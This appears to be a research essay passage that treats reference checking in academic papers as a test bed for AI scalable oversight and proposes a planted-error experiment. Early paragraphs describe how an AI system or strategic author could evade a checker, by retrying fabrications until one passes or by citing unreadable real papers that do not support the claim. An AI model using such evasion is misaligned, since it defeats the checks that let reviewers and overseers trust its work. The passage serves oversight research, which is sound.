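Most people who cite fabricated works don't seem to be trying to fool anyone. The fabrications are spread thinly across papers, which fits the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that authors accept a mix of real and invented references from a chatbot without fully checking them. Many of these authors are new to publishing. On SSRN, 51.0% of the affected papers had a last author with no publications before 2023, as did 32.1% on arXiv.

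Oversight researchers worry about AI systems that make errors deliberately, or that learn during training which errors go unpunished. A checker with a high detection rate may not stop such a system. Suppose a checker catches 99% of the fabricated references that careless authors submit. An author who can run the same checker privately could keep inventing references until one passed. This would take about 100 attempts on average if each had an independent 1% chance of passing. At four cents per attempt, the price Russinovich and colleagues paid to check a whole paper, it would cost about $4.

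An even easier option for a strategic author is to cite a real paper that few people can read and that does not support the claim. The citation would pass the existence check on the first attempt. Mocan and colleagues' software could not obtain 65% of the sources cited in biomedical papers, so the author would have many to choose from. A method's success in removing fabricated references is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an AI system trying to get around it.

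Reference checking is also easier than scalable oversight because the checker need not be weaker than the author. A database lookup requires no understanding of the paper, and a journal can use a stronger model than the one that wrote the manuscript to check whether the cited sources support its claims. Supervisors of the most capable system will have no stronger model to use.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a gap in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different ability play games in which one tried to oversee or expose the other, and rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in 11. When the supervised system had a 400-point lead, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of Mafia (a party game about exposing hidden enemies) and 10.0% of attempts to find backdoors in code.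 This range suggests that the form of the task matters as well as the gap, but no reference check so far has tested the effect of either.

Reference checking is in one way a harder test than some AI oversight, because journals see only the finished manuscript, while a company can record every search its agent ran and every document it opened. If the record shows that the agent never opened a paper it cites, the overseer has reason to suspect the citation before reading anything else. A journal could get similar evidence only if authors kept and shared records of how they wrote.

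### An experiment with planted errors

References could provide a much better test of oversight than they have so far. Experimenters would plant errors in manuscripts, have some reviewers check them unaided and others check them with software, and also run the software by itself. Specialists with no time limit would check the same manuscripts to confirm that the errors can be found and to provide the expert standard for a sandwiching experiment.

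Each manuscript could contain one fabricated reference, one real title with the wrong authors, one source that does not support its claim, and one conclusion that goes beyond the paper's evidence. Checking these errors ranges from a simple lookup to a judgement on which experts may disagree. To create the overstated conclusion, the experimenters should take a paper whose conclusion specialists accept and strengthen that conclusion until nearly all of them object. The test would then cover only clear cases, as TASTE does, but these are enough to show whether performance drops.

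Some manuscripts should have no planted errors. If every manuscript contained a fabricated reference, reviewers would soon expect one and look harder than usual. Manuscripts without planted errors would still contain real ones. At the rate Baethge and Jergas found, a medical paper with 40 references already has about ten wrong quotations. Reviewers would be right to flag these, so the specialists would also have to judge flags that don't match a planted error.

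The planted errors should resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues report that the real bad references in their benchmark usually contain several errors at once, while those a program made by altering good references rarely do. A reference with an invented title, an impossible page range and a dead DOI gives a checker three chances to notice something wrong. Copying the pattern of errors found in published audits would keep the test as hard as real checking.

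Reviewers with and without software must have the same amount of time, because software creates work as well as saving it. Suppose each reviewer has half an hour and needs three minutes per support check. Working alone, the reviewer can check 10 of the paper's 62 quotations and has a 16% chance of reaching the planted quotation error. Software that catches 81% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of good quotations would produce about 21 flags. The reviewer could check 10 of those, so the chance of finding the error becomes

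0.81 × 10/21 = 39%.

With unlimited time, the software would have helped find 81% of errors, so a test without a time limit would exaggerate its value. If the software could obtain only 35% of the sources, the reviewer would have time to check every flag but would find only 0.81 × 0.35, or 28%, of errors, plus a few more in the remaining minutes. These predictions assume that reviewers recognize an error whenever they check it, which the experiment would also test.

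The experiment does not need to be large. About 60 manuscripts for each group of reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 39%. At half an hour per manuscript, the two groups would need 60 hours in total, or 120 if they also reviewed an equal number of manuscripts without planted errors. Detecting smaller differences between error types would take more manuscripts, and the specialists' time would probably be the largest expense.

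At least one type of error should be unknown to the software's developers. A separate team could design it after the developers submit their final version. This is needed because bibtex-updater was much better at catching wrong authors on the benchmark its developers built alongside it than on other data. Kim and colleagues warn that the program may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of error.

Their benchmark partly provides such a test. They wrote some references by hand to evade particular detection methods, and included three types of error that they couldn't trace to a documented case. They also hold back 454 references. But this hidden set has the same 14 types as the public ones, and 109 of its 244 bad references alter the details of a paper whose correct record is in the public data. A developer who tuned a program on the public records could have an advantage on those 109.

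The main result should be the number of errors that nobody caught, reported separately for each type and then weighted by how common that type is in real papers. An unweighted total would depend on which errors the experimenters chose to plant. For example, if half of the planted errors were fabricated references, a tool that checks whether references exist would seem to remove half of the problem. The experimenters should also count good references that reviewers reject, because otherwise a group could win by flagging everything.

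Researchers have already done several parts of this experiment separately.

| Part | Existing work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People look for planted errors | Schroter and colleagues | The errors were in methods, not references |
| Software looks for planted errors in references | Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues | The main comparisons include no human reviewers |
| Comparison of people, software and both | McAleese and colleagues | The task was reviewing code |
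| Error types unknown to the developers | Partly Kim and colleagues | The hidden set repeats the public types |
| Models judge work that has no agreed answer | Baig and colleagues | It covers proposals, not finished papers |

No published study seems to have combined these parts to check references with a fixed number of human hours. The most informative result would be how quickly the benefit of software shrinks from one kind of error to the next. If reviewers with software left far fewer fabricated references and unsupported claims but just as many unwarranted conclusions, the software would have solved the problem of volume but not of difficulty. If they left more unwarranted conclusions than reviewers working alone, the software would be drawing their attention away from errors it can't detect. Only a clear reduction in both unwarranted conclusions and unfamiliar errors would be good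 evidence that similar help could work where nobody can look up the answer.
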